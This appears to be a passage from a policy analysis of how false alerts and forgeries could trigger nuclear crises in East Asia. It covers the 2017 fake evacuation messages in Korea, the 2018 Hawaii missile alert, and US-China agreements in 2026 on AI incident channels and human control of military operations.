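On 21 September 2017, American military families and civilian staff in South Korea received fake text and social media messages ordering them to evacuate, which was close to the first step of the Korean scenario. Two days earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States might have to "totally destroy" North Korea.

The American command in South Korea publicly disowned the messages the same day. It told people not to open links and to confirm evacuation instructions with their units, and counterintelligence officers began investigating. No one appears to have publicly named a culprit, so the motive is unknown. There are no reports of a mass departure or a North Korean military response. The hoax reached its intended readers without modern AI, but nobody has shown that Kim learned of it.

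At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent a false alert to residents' phones, warning of an incoming ballistic missile and saying that this was not a drill. An officer had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The military confirmed within about three minutes that there had been no launch, and the agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20. A missile from North Korea would have taken about 20 minutes to reach Hawaii, but the agency did not send a correction to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the warning.

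The agency had no correction message ready. Its head resigned, and the agency later dismissed the officer, began requiring two people to send an alert and prepared a cancellation message in advance. Three days after the Hawaii alert, the Japanese broadcaster NHK also wrongly reported a North Korean launch, but it corrected the mistake within about five minutes.

Neither alert shows that a false warning could start a war, because the officers responsible for American forces had their own sensors and were not deceived. The Hawaii case shows that a government can know for half an hour that an alert is false before it tells everyone who needs to know. If North Korean officers had seen Hawaii's alert during a crisis, they might have expected American retaliation for a missile they had never fired. To prevent that misunderstanding, the United States would have had to reassure North Korea as well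 as the people of Hawaii.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China spent much of 2026 discussing AI and military crises, but they made little visible progress on AI in nuclear systems. At their May summit in Beijing, Presidents Trump and Xi adopted the phrase "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* notes that the phrase concerned politics and economics as much as the military balance. The White House also announced a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, which China did not affirm in its statements.

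Before the September summit in Washington, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association urged the US and Chinese presidents to open high-level talks on nuclear risk and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. He argued that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with China on nuclear weapons. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. But the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026).

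American and Chinese military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss faster ways to communicate in a crisis (Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026)). China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026) reports that the two militaries held separate talks in Shanghai later that month on safety at sea and in the air. In the Russian magazine Profil, Tserkovny (2026) summarises a South China Morning Post report that disagreements within the American administration were slowing the memorandum.

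On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said afterwards that both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work.

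Bessent's description is wider than the Biden–Xi statement of 2024 because it covers conventional operations, but does not mention nuclear weapons. China had already moved in that direction. Saalman notes that its November 2025 white paper calls for human control over "relevant weapons systems" and no longer singles out nuclear ones. A broad promise could help with the hijacked drones and automated air defences that might start a conventional war. Neither the broad promise nor the narrower one ensures that the humans in control have accurate information.

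The incident channel could be more useful against a plotter. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes plans for the two countries to alert each other directly to serious AI incidents and exchange testing methods. If the channel also covered forgeries, Beijing could send Washington a suspicious recording and ask for evidence about it. But governments do not always answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

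### How the region differs from South Asia

Intercontinental missiles take about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, which gives both countries more time to decide than India and Pakistan have. They would have less time in a war over Taiwan, when both might be firing shorter-range missiles at ships and bases. A North Korean missile can reach Seoul as quickly as an Indian missile can reach many targets in Pakistan, but Washington does not have to fire before the missile lands, because North Korea cannot destroy America's submarines. Among these states, a third party that needed a hurried decision would do best to deceive Pyongyang.

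East Asia's clearest advantage is that third parties there have less motive to provoke a nuclear war. No group in the region has a record of provoking fighting between nuclear rivals, as South Asia's militants do. The region's governments may want a limited crisis, as Yoon allegedly did, but nearly all of them would suffer in a nuclear war. Russia, the government best placed to stay out of such a war, would have reason to fear being found out.

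Channels of contact vary more within East Asia than between East Asia and South Asia. Washington and Beijing have several, most of them untested in a crisis as serious as those between India and Pakistan. Pyongyang stopped answering South Korea's hotlines in April 2023, though the American-led UN Command has kept a telephone line to the North's army at Panmunjom. Public statements sometimes serve the same purpose. When South Korea's president expressed regret over a drone incursion in 2026, Kim Jong Un's sister responded positively, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, April 7, 2026*. That exchange helped after the incident was over, but public statements would be a slow way to expose a false report while launchers were already moving.
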